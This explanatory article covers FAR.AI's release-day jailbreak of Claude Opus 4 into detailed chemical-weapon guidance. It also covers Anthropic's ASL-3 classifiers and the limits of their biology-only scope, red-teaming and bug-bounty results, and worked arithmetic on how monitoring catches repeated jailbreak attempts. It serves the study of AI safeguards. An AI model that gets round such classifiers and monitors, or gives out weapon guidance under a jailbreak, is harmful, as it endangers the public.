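# FAR.AI's extraction of chemical-weapons guidance from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

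## What Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were meant to stop

Claude Opus 4 is a large language model that the American AI company Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. It was the first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's stronger protections against theft and against misuse for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. On the day of the release, Ian McKenzie of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, obtained detailed chemical-weapons guidance from the model. Whether this means ASL-3 failed depends on what Anthropic had committed to prevent. The main text of its launch documents refers to CBRN weapons, but a footnote refers only to biological weapons.

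### The policy and the decision to apply it

ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which bases a model's protections on its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2023) published the first version that September, and version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4. A model needs stronger protections if it reaches one of the policy's capability thresholds, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below them. Every earlier Claude model had run under the baseline level, ASL-2. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic judges its own compliance, and a breach carries no outside penalty except perhaps a loss of reputation, as Perrigo noted in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

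Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the launch, describes the relevant threshold as the point at which a model could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this line, but it had not found that the model did so. Most of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 could only establish, through a low score, that a model falls short of a threshold. A high score did not prove that the model had crossed it.

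One trial measured uplift, which is how much more a model improves someone's ability to make a weapon than other sources do. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk and five times as the point of significant additional risk. The result was below the limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger. The five-times figure was odd because five times 25% is 125%, as the commentary *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* pointed out. Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, where Anthropic took anything above 0.80 as a sign that a model had reached the threshold, and 0.72 on another. It did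 better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the 27 that would have caused alarm and one fewer than an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic called the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action" and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He was describing the risk that a novice terrorist could make a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible, and he gave examples of pathogens, such as something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

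### The layers of protection against misuse

The oldest layer, which ASL-3 inherits from ASL-2, is training Claude to refuse requests for help in causing harm. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 on tens of thousands of simple, plainly forbidden requests, on subjects from bioweapons to hate speech, the model gave a harmless reply 98.43% of the time. Adding the ASL-3 safeguards raised the figure only to 98.76%, but they blocked every harmful response to the biology prompts.

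Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the company's argument that it had met its own standard, acknowledges that widely known jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, defeat the refusals most AI models are trained to give. The main addition under ASL-3 was therefore a second defence outside the model, called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's replies in real time and block dangerous material. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that might be acceptable but touched on the threat, and those that were clearly harmless. It used this to generate artificial prompts and answers of each sort, then trained the classifiers on them to block the harmful exchanges and allow the rest. In a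 plan from October 2024, Anthropic described a classifier that updates its score as the answer is written, so that users need not wait for a check at the end. Organisations with a legitimate need for blocked material can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants after vetting them.

In offline monitoring, more powerful classifiers check the traffic again later, when no user is waiting for a response. They catch more than the live classifiers do but cannot intervene immediately. Anthropic uses their results to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed and how often the live classifiers block harmless requests.

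Anthropic also pays outsiders to break the system. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, against the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That programme had turned up one universal jailbreak by the time Opus 4 came out, when a new programme on Opus 4 replaced it. A spokesperson told Perrigo that Anthropic had patched the jailbreak and paid the finder $25,000. Outside firms also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

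The last layer is repair. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifiers on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier tests, split by date. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the rate of false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, though putting it into service could take days. Anthropic allowed itself weeks to months to respond to an attack that exposed a more basic weakness.

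ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls to stop non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run Claude without these safeguards.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

The RSP requires that the safeguards make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Anthropic conceded that this wording can reasonably be read in more than one way. It chose to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals make and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejected a stricter reading, which would have required it to guard against every path or stop every attempt, because it considered this out of proportion to the benefit.

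After consulting specialists, including the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, Anthropic concluded that the most likely attacker would have some scientific education but no expertise in weapons. The project would take weeks or months, require skill as well as knowledge, and fail easily, so the attacker would ask for advice dozens of times along the way. They would need a jailbreak that keeps working as the questions change, and one that yields a single forbidden answer would be of little use.

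Universal jailbreaks are central to ASL-3. Anthropic defined them as "systematic prompting strategies that can reliably bypass an AI system's safety mechanisms", and counted both the model and the classifiers around it as safety mechanisms. In its safeguards report, Anthropic narrowed the concern to "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which carry over from one dangerous question to the next in the same field and leave the model's answers about as detailed and correct as they would be without safeguards. Both properties are matters of degree, so there is no sharp point at which a jailbreak becomes universal.

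Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It did not promise that there would be none. Kaplan told Perrigo that it would be a very simple story if Anthropic could say its systems "could never be jailbroken".

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the ASL-3 misuse measures are not meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN, defend against jailbreaks that are not universal, or withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. The safeguards report adds that protection is weaker against threats for which a small amount of guidance is enough, and against approaches to CBRN weapons other than those Anthropic had concentrated on.

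The argument is weak where it assumes that an attacker would need a model's help throughout a long project. A novice might instead get a complete plan in one short session and carry it out alone, and would then need a jailbreak to work only for that session. Anthropic said it could not judge with confidence how likely this was. It "provisionally" left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months available would gain far more from continuing advice. Much of the threat model is also secret, because Anthropic did not want to point would-be attackers to the most promising routes. Outsiders therefore cannot check the assumption about long projects, though they can follow the reasoning from it to universal jailbreaks.

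### Tests before the release

The largest body of evidence in the safeguards report comes from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat safeguards to report their weaknesses. Anthropic set a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. To finish, a participant had to get a sufficiently detailed answer to all eight, and an automatic grader gave feedback on each attempt. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four finished. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three hours of active work to get the eighth.

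Anthropic also compared the jailbroken answers with those of a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards. The helpful-only model gave more detail on seven of the eight questions, and on one of them it scored 8.6 against 5.1 for the jailbroken answers. The jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on the second question, 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that participants had no reason to look for more detail once they had a passing score and moved on, which makes the gap weaker evidence. In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that kept most of the model's detail.

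None of these people attacked the classifiers that later guarded Opus 4. The production versions were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms, so it warned that they might be less robust than the results implied.

The safeguards report's results for the release candidates come mostly from automated tests and focus heavily on biology. The classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of items in two outside question sets, whose makers had left out the most hazardous material. They blocked every item from an internal biology trial. Anthropic also disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak methods to make about 10,000 test items, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. On a collection of attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing, they blocked 98.3%, while the previous system blocked 93.1%.

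A small trial then tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. Twenty-four people with science backgrounds but no biology experience, in three equal groups, spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the search group, within statistical error, while the unguarded-model group did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that others would degrade the model as badly.

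### The footnote on biological weapons

Anthropic used the term CBRN throughout its launch documents. In the announcement, it described measures "narrowly focused" on keeping the model from helping with dangerous work on CBRN weapons, and classifiers trained on "harmful and harmless CBRN-related prompts and completions". In the longer report, Anthropic said it believed it had met the RSP's standard of robustness for the model's "CBRN-related capabilities".

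A footnote to the description of the classifiers in that same report gives a much narrower scope. "Initially they are focused exclusively on biological weapons," Anthropic wrote, "although we are evaluating a potential expansion in scope to some other CBRN threats." A footnote in the announcement has the same wording but adds a reason, "as we believe these account for the vast majority of the risk". "They" refers to the real-time classifiers in the report and to the ASL-3 misuse measures as a whole in the announcement.

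Anthropic does not seem to have added the restriction in response to jailbreaks. A reader commenting on *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* had missed it at first, but then found it in the earliest archived copies of the announcement they could find, so any edit must have come within hours of publication. An update to the bug-bounty page dated 22 May also fits the narrow reading, since Anthropic described the "uses of concern" under ASL-3 there as those that "elicit information related to biological threats".

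The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and the public challenge used only chemical questions. By the footnote's account, the first production version did not cover chemical weapons, so Anthropic's best-known evidence that such classifiers are hard to beat came from a field outside that version's scope. Anthropic said in the system card that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own, so as to prioritize biology, and drew instead on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. It added that it had "some mitigations for chemical risks" in place, but did not describe them. Going by the footnote, someone who asked Opus 4 about chemical weapons on 22 May would have faced those mitigations and the model's refusal training, but not the new classifiers.

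## What FAR.AI reported and how Anthropic responded

FAR.AI researches AI safety, holds workshops for researchers and policymakers, and tests the safeguards on commercial models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Gleave, has a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Berkeley, and previously worked at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile. Ian McKenzie, who tested Opus 4, was a research engineer at the nonprofit.

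### The test on release day

Anthropic released Opus 4 on the morning of 22 May 2025, Pacific time, and McKenzie attacked it the same day. FAR.AI reported in its second-quarter newsletter, *Building Bridges* (2025), that he had bypassed Claude's ASL-3 protections and got the model to "generate detailed instructions on manufacturing a chemical weapon". In his review of the release, *Claude 4 You*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the attack as a six-hour test.

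McKenzie drew on FAR.AI's earlier research into defeating systems that stack several safety checks, an approach known as defence in depth. The six hours do not include that research, and someone starting without it would probably have needed longer.

Gleave then described the result in a public thread on X, part of which Mowshowitz quoted. Gleave wrote that the team had got past both layers of classifiers, though the layer that checks Claude's replies had occasionally blocked one. The blocking is a little surprising because, according to Anthropic's footnote, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons. FAR.AI may have run into the unspecified "mitigations for chemical risks" Anthropic had mentioned in its system card, or the biology classifiers may sometimes have flagged chemistry.

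Mowshowitz wrote that Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, had also succeeded that day, "at least for the basic stuff", and that this was no surprise.

Mowshowitz called FAR.AI's method a simple "universal jailbreak", but the published evidence only partly supports the label. Gleave wrote of a series of questions, so the method worked on more than one question. But on the first day FAR.AI claimed success with only one weapon, and it wrote in *Building Bridges* that it had "refined this method to work in other domains" afterwards.

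### What the model produced

FAR.AI did not name the weapon in its newsletter, but people who discussed the test on internet forums said it was sarin, a nerve agent. In the newsletter, FAR.AI described the output only as "detailed". It did not give the output's length or name anyone who had checked whether the instructions were correct. Publishing the instructions in full would have let others check them, but it would also have spread the guidance FAR.AI was warning about.

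The test therefore showed that Opus 4 would write what experienced red-teamers took to be detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. FAR.AI did not test whether a novice could have made the weapon from them. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a forum post written in response to the episode, reported that the jailbreakers thought the output would make sarin materially easier to produce, but objected that "we don't have any way to know this". The post argued that AI companies and outside evaluators had measured how much dangerous information models give out, but not how useful it is in absolute terms. Some of the relevant chemistry was already public, though it started from illegal materials.

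The author proposed giving people with little or no scientific training a budget, some equipment and access to a model, then asking them to do a harmless laboratory task such as making ibuprofen. Repeating this with different models and tasks would show how much instruction an amateur needs, and the records could be used to assess jailbroken output like FAR.AI's. The author doubted that a university would allow it, because of the danger of letting untrained people work in a laboratory.

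One reader overstated Anthropic's work by replying that it had already done exactly this for biology, though not for chemistry. Participants in Anthropic's biology trial only wrote plans, so the trial measured just the first part of what a novice would need to do.

A jailbreak can also damage the answers it extracts, as Anthropic's public challenge had suggested. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a person who does not already know the right answer might get half a dozen wrong ones first and be unable to tell which is right. The commenter had looked at a widely shared sarin jailbreak, apparently FAR.AI's, and found parts of the output implausible. That was one person's quick reading, and it does not settle whether the rest was sound. But it shows why fluent, detailed output is weak evidence of usable output, particularly when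 the people who obtained it are specialists in AI.

### What Anthropic had said about the danger

Gleave misstated Anthropic's position when he wrote in the thread that the company had noted "they thought Claude 4 could provide significant uplift to terrorists". Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out.

Anyone who got past the safeguards had access to a model whose danger Anthropic had not been able to establish, and the tests that worried the company were about biology. The result would seem more alarming if Anthropic had found that Opus 4 could significantly help terrorists.

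The mistake is understandable, because Kaplan had told Perrigo that Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He had also said of making a dangerous virus that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". A reader who missed his caveats could easily think Anthropic believed the danger was real.

Anthropic has kept to its more cautious position. More than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, Holden Karnofsky, who advises it on the RSP, reported in the LessWrong post that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky wrote the post in a personal capacity, but he works for Anthropic, so the post is good evidence of what the company believed and not an independent judgment of the risk.

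### Anthropic's response

Anthropic does not appear to have made any public statement about the test in May or June 2025. The closest was a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Claude 4 You* by someone who evidently worked at Anthropic, since they referred to "our strongest ASL-3 protections". The commenter quoted the footnote on biological weapons and concluded that "none of the stuff Pliny or FAR did is actually in scope". Both attacks involved chemical weapons.

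This was a reply to a blogger on a forum, and it did not reach everyone who had seen Gleave's thread. The commenter did not say whether the output was accurate, what protection Opus 4 did have against chemical misuse, or whether Anthropic meant to fix the weakness.

FAR.AI wrote in its second-quarter newsletter that it was discussing with Anthropic how to mitigate the vulnerabilities, and that it would share more after a period of responsible disclosure. Responsible disclosure is a convention from computer security in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker first and withholds the details to give the maker time to fix it. FAR.AI did not say in the newsletter whether it had contacted Anthropic before Gleave posted the thread in May.

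In its next newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported that it had found "critical vulnerabilities" in the safeguards of Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, including those against CBRN misuse, and had worked with both companies to mitigate the risks. It gave more detail about GPT-5, whose safeguards it had tested with OpenAI before release. FAR.AI bypassed all the safeguards that work in real time, and OpenAI mitigated that flaw before releasing the model. Opus 4 was already public when McKenzie attacked it, so anyone else who found the same method could have used it until Anthropic closed the gap.

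Gleave wrote in the same newsletter that many of the problems FAR.AI finds still had no technical solutions. He also announced that FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million to work on them, and FAR.AI appealed for further donations, including for red-teaming and CBRN defences. FAR.AI thus had an interest in showing that it could break leading models and that its findings led to repairs. That is no reason to disbelieve FAR.AI, but the account of what Anthropic did in private comes almost entirely from it.

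### The correction and the later biology bypass

FAR.AI publicly corrected its original claim in the discussion that followed Karnofsky's February 2026 post. Karnofsky had called Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, for the uses it most wanted to prevent, a partial success of the RSP. Researchers had prioritized the Constitutional Classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy, and many departments then had to cooperate to run the classifiers in the company's products. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

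Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed that this was a success. "Basically all models can be jailbroken with roughly 10 hours of effort", he wrote in the discussion, citing FAR.AI's thread. Ten hours is very little compared with the time it takes to build a biological weapon, so having to find a jailbreak would barely slow down a serious attacker. Habryka meant jailbreaks for a single question and accepted that universal ones were much harder to find. He also acknowledged that Anthropic might still have met its ASL-3 commitments, and said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

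A commenter whom others addressed as Drake replied that FAR.AI had targeted a chemical weapon, which the footnote had explicitly put out of scope, so instructions for sarin were not "much evidence either way" about the protections for biology. Drake guessed that comparable help with dangerous pathogens would be significantly harder to extract, especially with the improved classifiers of 2026. But Drake conceded part of Habryka's argument, agreeing that concentrating on universal jailbreaks is hard to justify if attackers can develop new jailbreaks themselves as they go. Drake asked whether anyone knew of a jailbreak for a single biological topic that had got past the current classifiers without an extremely large effort.

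Habryka had thought FAR.AI's test was an example. He had looked for anyone saying otherwise in the places where the thread was posted and found nothing. The Anthropic commenter had made the correction on Habryka's forum, under a different post.

Someone from FAR.AI then replied, "Drake is right, sorry for the confusion". They said FAR.AI had not meant to mislead anyone and had missed the footnote when it put the thread together. The explanation is plausible, since at least one other careful reader had missed it too. However, FAR.AI had repeated the claim in its newsletter, where it wrote of bypassing "ASL-3 protections" without mentioning that they were limited to biology.

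The same person also reported that FAR.AI had later found a vulnerability that let it bypass the filters for biology as well. FAR.AI reported the flaw, and Anthropic patched it. The work took about 40 person-hours, compared with six hours for the original test, and produced a general method that could extract information "in a range of settings". This result bears more directly on ASL-3 because FAR.AI bypassed the protections that Anthropic had described as its strongest, in the field they were built for. The time spent was close to the 50-hour average for people who finished Anthropic's public challenge, although those people had attacked a prototype.

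The FAR.AI member did not date the biology bypass. It may well be the refined method that FAR.AI mentioned in its second-quarter newsletter. If so, FAR.AI found it within weeks of the release, and Anthropic probably patched it by the autumn. FAR.AI has given few details of what the method extracted, so it is hard to judge how useful the answers would have been to an attacker. The member wrote that they did not know how likely it was that further vulnerabilities of this kind existed.

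Another point in the discussion was that even if a jailbreak takes only about ten hours to find, the attacker has to send many failed attempts first, which give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to detect the attack. FAR.AI's figures for hours worked do not show whether Anthropic noticed either attack while it was going on.

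## Did the safeguards give real or illusory safety?

Three months before Opus 4 came out, FAR.AI called the safeguards of other models "illusory", but it does not appear to have used the word about Opus 4. *Illusory Safety* (2025), by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues including Gleave, called the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1 "illusory and easily removed". Anyone can download that model's weights. The paper said the same of the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune, or train further on their own data.

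The weakness also differed, since FAR.AI had removed the older models' refusals by training them further, whereas McKenzie attacked Opus 4 through prompts alone. Murphy and colleagues complained that developers barely seemed to be trying to defend their fine-tunable models, and that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three commercial ones. ASL-3's Constitutional Classifiers include such a filter, so they added a kind of protection that FAR.AI had found missing, though only for a narrow set of topics.

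The February report's warning about risk compensation, the tendency of people who feel protected to take bigger risks, does apply to Opus 4. Murphy and colleagues feared that illusory safety would lead people to underestimate the dangers of AI until it was too late to avoid great harm. A safeguard that stops many attacks can still give illusory safety in this sense if people rely on it for more protection than it provides.

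### Relying on safeguards to release a model

AI companies began to rely much more heavily on safeguards in 2025. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) explained that a company can argue either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe despite having them. Until May 2025, companies said their models lacked such capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology, so their claims of safety depended on blocking misuse and preventing theft of the models.

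The charge that the safeguards gave illusory safety is serious because, under the RSP, Anthropic could release Opus 4 only with protections it judged good enough. If those protections were weaker than the company believed, they may have done harm as well as good, by allowing the release of a model it would otherwise have held back.

Anthropic did at least publish evidence of how dangerous the model might be if the safeguards failed. In its newsletter *FAR.AI 2025 Q1* (2025), FAR.AI had argued that testing a model only after adding safeguards gives a misleading impression of safety, and that companies should report results from before and after. Anthropic had done this for biology but not for chemistry, where it also didn't apply its strongest safeguard. The worry about risk compensation is therefore more justified for chemical weapons, although Anthropic thought they posed much less of the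 risk.

Mowshowitz saw the release as cautious. He argued that a company that does not know how much danger it is in should act as if the danger is real, and that Anthropic had done so without waiting for proof. He thought Anthropic would probably find that it had not needed ASL-3 yet, and said that lowering the protections again in that case would show that the system was working.

Which view is right depends on what Anthropic would have done without the classifiers. If it would have released Opus 4 under ASL-2, the classifiers could hardly have made matters worse. If it would have delayed the release, flawed classifiers shortened the delay. The RSP in force at the time implied that Anthropic should wait. But Karnofsky later wrote that he had never seen such policies as a way to get responsible companies to slow down while others did not. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment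 to slow down alone. A long delay in 2025 therefore seems unlikely.

### Ten hours against several months

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argued that roughly ten hours of jailbreaking would barely slow a serious attacker. He put the chance that jailbreaking would remain "at most a moderate obstacle" at 75% or more. He thought Anthropic should admit that its models' resistance to jailbreaking did not make a substantial difference in any serious attack and was not on track to.

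He reasoned that if universal jailbreaks were easy to develop, someone would have published one, which anyone else could then paste in with almost no effort, but nobody had. He thought jailbreaks for a single question were the better comparison, though, because apparently anyone who tried moderately hard could find one.

The weak point is extrapolating from one question to a whole project. Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers. If each of 60 questions took another ten hours, the jailbreaking alone would take 600 hours, or 15 40-hour weeks. If a single method that took ten hours to develop worked on all 60, the delay would be trivial. Anthropic's public challenge suggests something in between. The shortest time anyone there needed for the last answer was three hours. At that rate, 60 questions would take 180 hours, or more than four 40-hour weeks.

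These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. Anthropic reported that participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader to answer the sixth question, and a real attacker would have no grader. But the production classifiers may have been weaker than those in the challenge, and FAR.AI's six-hour method worked on a series of questions.

Anthropic had considered whether an attacker might develop a private universal jailbreak, and thought the attacker was unlikely to succeed. The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly, because Anthropic could start fixing the vulnerability once it learned of it. To keep skilled people looking, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. It also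 thought a black-market purchase unlikely, because the seller would have to find buyers who kept the method secret, and the buyer would run an extra risk of detection.

FAR.AI's later biology bypass counts against this reasoning, because it took only about 40 person-hours and a malicious group would have kept it secret. But FAR.AI's researchers are professionals at breaking AI systems, and Anthropic was mainly worried about novices. Habryka's argument is strongest for a group that has or can recruit a capable jailbreaker, and much weaker for a lone amateur who would have to learn jailbreaking as well as biology.

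Gleave has come to a middle position. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that red-teamers and developers may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, since a single answer could supply a key step in making a complicated weapon. But he said that finding a separate jailbreak for every question is generally much harder, and that this is enough to deter many attackers.

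### How repeated questions expose an attacker

Mowshowitz did not expect ASL-3 to stop a sufficiently determined attacker. He thought it was meant to make jailbreaks harder to carry out and easier to detect, with improvements over time. But he saw what he called an obvious problem: if Anthropic could not keep Claude from giving out the formula for sarin, how would it stop Claude from giving long instructions for something worse?

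His main answer was that a project with many steps is hard for an attacker to finish. Each step might fail or give them away, so over enough steps they would probably get caught. If each step also needs its own jailbreak, the project takes a lot of work. Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns across a conversation, which can expose someone whose individual messages seem innocent. Finally, a jailbreak may degrade the model's answers enough that it can explain sarin but not the more dangerous things Anthropic was worried about.

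An example with invented numbers shows how much a reusable jailbreak could lower an attacker's chance of getting caught. Suppose an attacker asks 60 questions, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing them. The chance of getting through all 60 unnoticed is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so the chance of getting caught is about 70%. If a reusable jailbreak cuts the risk to 0.1% per question, the chance of getting caught falls to 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%.

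This is why both sides care whether a jailbreak is universal. An attacker who needs many answers has to take the larger risk many times unless they have a universal jailbreak. If they do, asking more questions adds very little risk, and most of the protection Mowshowitz described disappears.

Anthropic's assumption of a long project matters a great deal. By the same calculation, someone who could get everything they needed from five questions, at 2% each, would have only about a 10% chance of exposure. Making attackers find their own jailbreaks also adds protection. Someone who made 100 failed attempts, again at 2% each, would have an 87% chance of exposure before the project had properly begun. Copying a working jailbreak from a public forum would avoid that risk, which helps to explain why Anthropic worried most about publicly known ones.

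An attacker's questions are not independent, so a monitor that misses the first may miss the next for the same reason, which would make the 70% too high. A monitor that combines weak signals from many messages could do better. Anthropic's safeguards report gave no per-question detection rate, though the company planned to measure how well its monitoring identified bug-bounty participants who had got past the defences. People outside Anthropic therefore cannot tell whether 2% is close to the real rate.

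Detection is also of little use unless it has consequences for the attacker. Gleave considers account bans weak because people can buy replacement accounts from resellers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic has barred users in China, yet everyone he knows there has a Claude account. He suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each new account expensive without forcing customers to identify themselves. Anthropic's RSP also lists reporting to law enforcement as a possible response, which would be much harder for an attacker to ignore.

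It is also uncertain whether jailbreaks damage the model's answers enough to provide real safety. Most of the jailbreaks Anthropic had found produced much worse information than an unguarded model would give, but Anthropic acknowledged that this varied. It added that it is often unclear whether the loss of quality is small enough for a jailbreak to count as highly effective. Gleave advises against relying on this loss for safety.

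Mowshowitz had doubts about his own explanation. He wrote that layered defence "only goes so far", and he worried that the distinctions Anthropic had drawn were "not fully real" and that the defences were not that robust. Still, he guessed that it would probably work out for now.

### Whether repair comes soon enough

Murphy and colleagues described security as asymmetric because a defender has to block every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. That description fits a jailbreak that gives the attacker everything at once. Over a long project, the advantage can shift to the defender, because the attacker has to keep succeeding and Anthropic may need to notice the attack only once.

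Gleave had spent a decade working on adversarial robustness, the study of how well AI systems withstand deliberate attack, and for much of it he doubted that anyone would solve the problem. By 2026 he thought that one kind of misuse, getting detailed harmful help over many exchanges, was "defense dominant with the right technologies". An attacker has to make a harmful request clear enough for the model to answer, then keep getting answers through thousands of words without triggering a monitor. Gleave's change of mind deserves some weight because he runs the organisation that broke Opus 4 and had long argued the opposite, but it doesn't settle how well the classifiers of May 2025 worked.

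Fixing a weakness can interrupt a long project even when detection fails. Anthropic said it could often do this in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers. An attacker who needed advice for three months would then probably have to find another jailbreak partway through, but the fix would come too late to affect one who got a complete plan in an afternoon.

However, Anthropic can start fixing a flaw only after learning of it. It learned of the biology bypass because FAR.AI reported it. A hostile group would have kept quiet, leaving Anthropic to find the flaw through monitoring, informants or luck. The patch is good evidence that Anthropic fixes flaws people report to it, but much weaker evidence that it would have found this one unaided.

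### The gap between "CBRN" and biology

The critics' strongest argument concerns what Anthropic told the public. If professional testers could miss the footnote about biology, many customers and policymakers probably missed it too. Anyone who thought the new classifiers guarded against chemical weapons was relying on a protection that, by Anthropic's own account, did not yet exist.

Anthropic's wording was misleading, though normal for the industry. In Anthropic's defense, the footnote was there from the start, or very nearly, and gave a reason for the restriction. Other companies have also used labels broader than their safeguards. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI wrote of "biological and chemical" capabilities but made clear elsewhere that it meant biological ones. Stein-Perlman also suspected that Google DeepMind mostly meant biology when it wrote "CBRN".

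There were practical reasons to begin with biology. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that companies' voluntary commitments had focused on biology, and that safeguards take about a year to refine before use. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already publish the names of chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive part is how to manufacture them, and much of that knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. A chemistry classifier as strict as the biology one would probably have blocked more legitimate work.

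All this justifies building the biology classifier first, but not Anthropic's statement that it had met the RSP's standard for "CBRN-related capabilities". Anthropic reached that conclusion by assuming an attacker whose chosen weapon was "in line with what we've built our classifier guards around". This assumption leaves out anyone who chooses a chemical weapon, so the argument cannot show that chemical misuse was difficult. Anthropic read the RSP as requiring it to obstruct only the most likely paths to harm, and that reading may well permit the omission. But readers of the main text could not tell which paths Anthropic had left open.

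### Whether the protection was worth building

Karnofsky claimed partial success by comparing Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks with what it would have been without something like the RSP. Habryka asked whether that resistance was enough to hinder a serious attacker. Both could be right, since the resistance could have improved a great deal and still been too weak to hinder such an attacker.

Anthropic's stated target was also closer to Karnofsky's standard. When the company wrote its ASL-3 commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and it set out to end that. Habryka observed that nobody had published an easily developed universal jailbreak, which suggests that Anthropic largely succeeded. If so, his complaint is that the company chose a target too modest to matter.

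Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that the researchers might have spent their time better on something else, though he liked the project for producing something useful fairly quickly. He also asked whether strong resistance on a few topics was better than moderate resistance on many. That question is especially relevant to FAR.AI's test, because Anthropic had concentrated on biology and FAR.AI extracted guidance on chemical weapons. Karnofsky had worked on the safeguards report himself, so his doubts are more telling than his praise.

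Stein-Perlman, who had no such involvement, judged in August 2025 that Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that its safeguards were "pretty robust", but not a complete and valid argument that the system was safe. He criticized xAI much more harshly, whose model did not refuse direct requests about synthesizing sarin. He also warned that some companies' protections seemed adequate when switched on, but it was unclear whether they were always on.

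That doubt was justified in Anthropic's case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left its biology filters off on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, so the filters offered no protection there, however well they did in tests. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

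Stein-Perlman nevertheless thought this kind of misuse was a relatively small problem. A company only needs to ensure that its model gives attackers no more help than they could get from openly downloadable, poorly guarded or stolen models. This limits the importance of FAR.AI's result, because someone seeking chemical weapons advice could have gone to a more compliant model. It also limits the benefit of Anthropic's classifiers, which could prevent only the harm that Opus 4 made possible beyond what its rivals already did. He was more concerned about the theft of model weights and about future models that pursue their own goals. Those problems are much harder, so he found it worrying that companies were still struggling with an easier one.

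### Where the positions part

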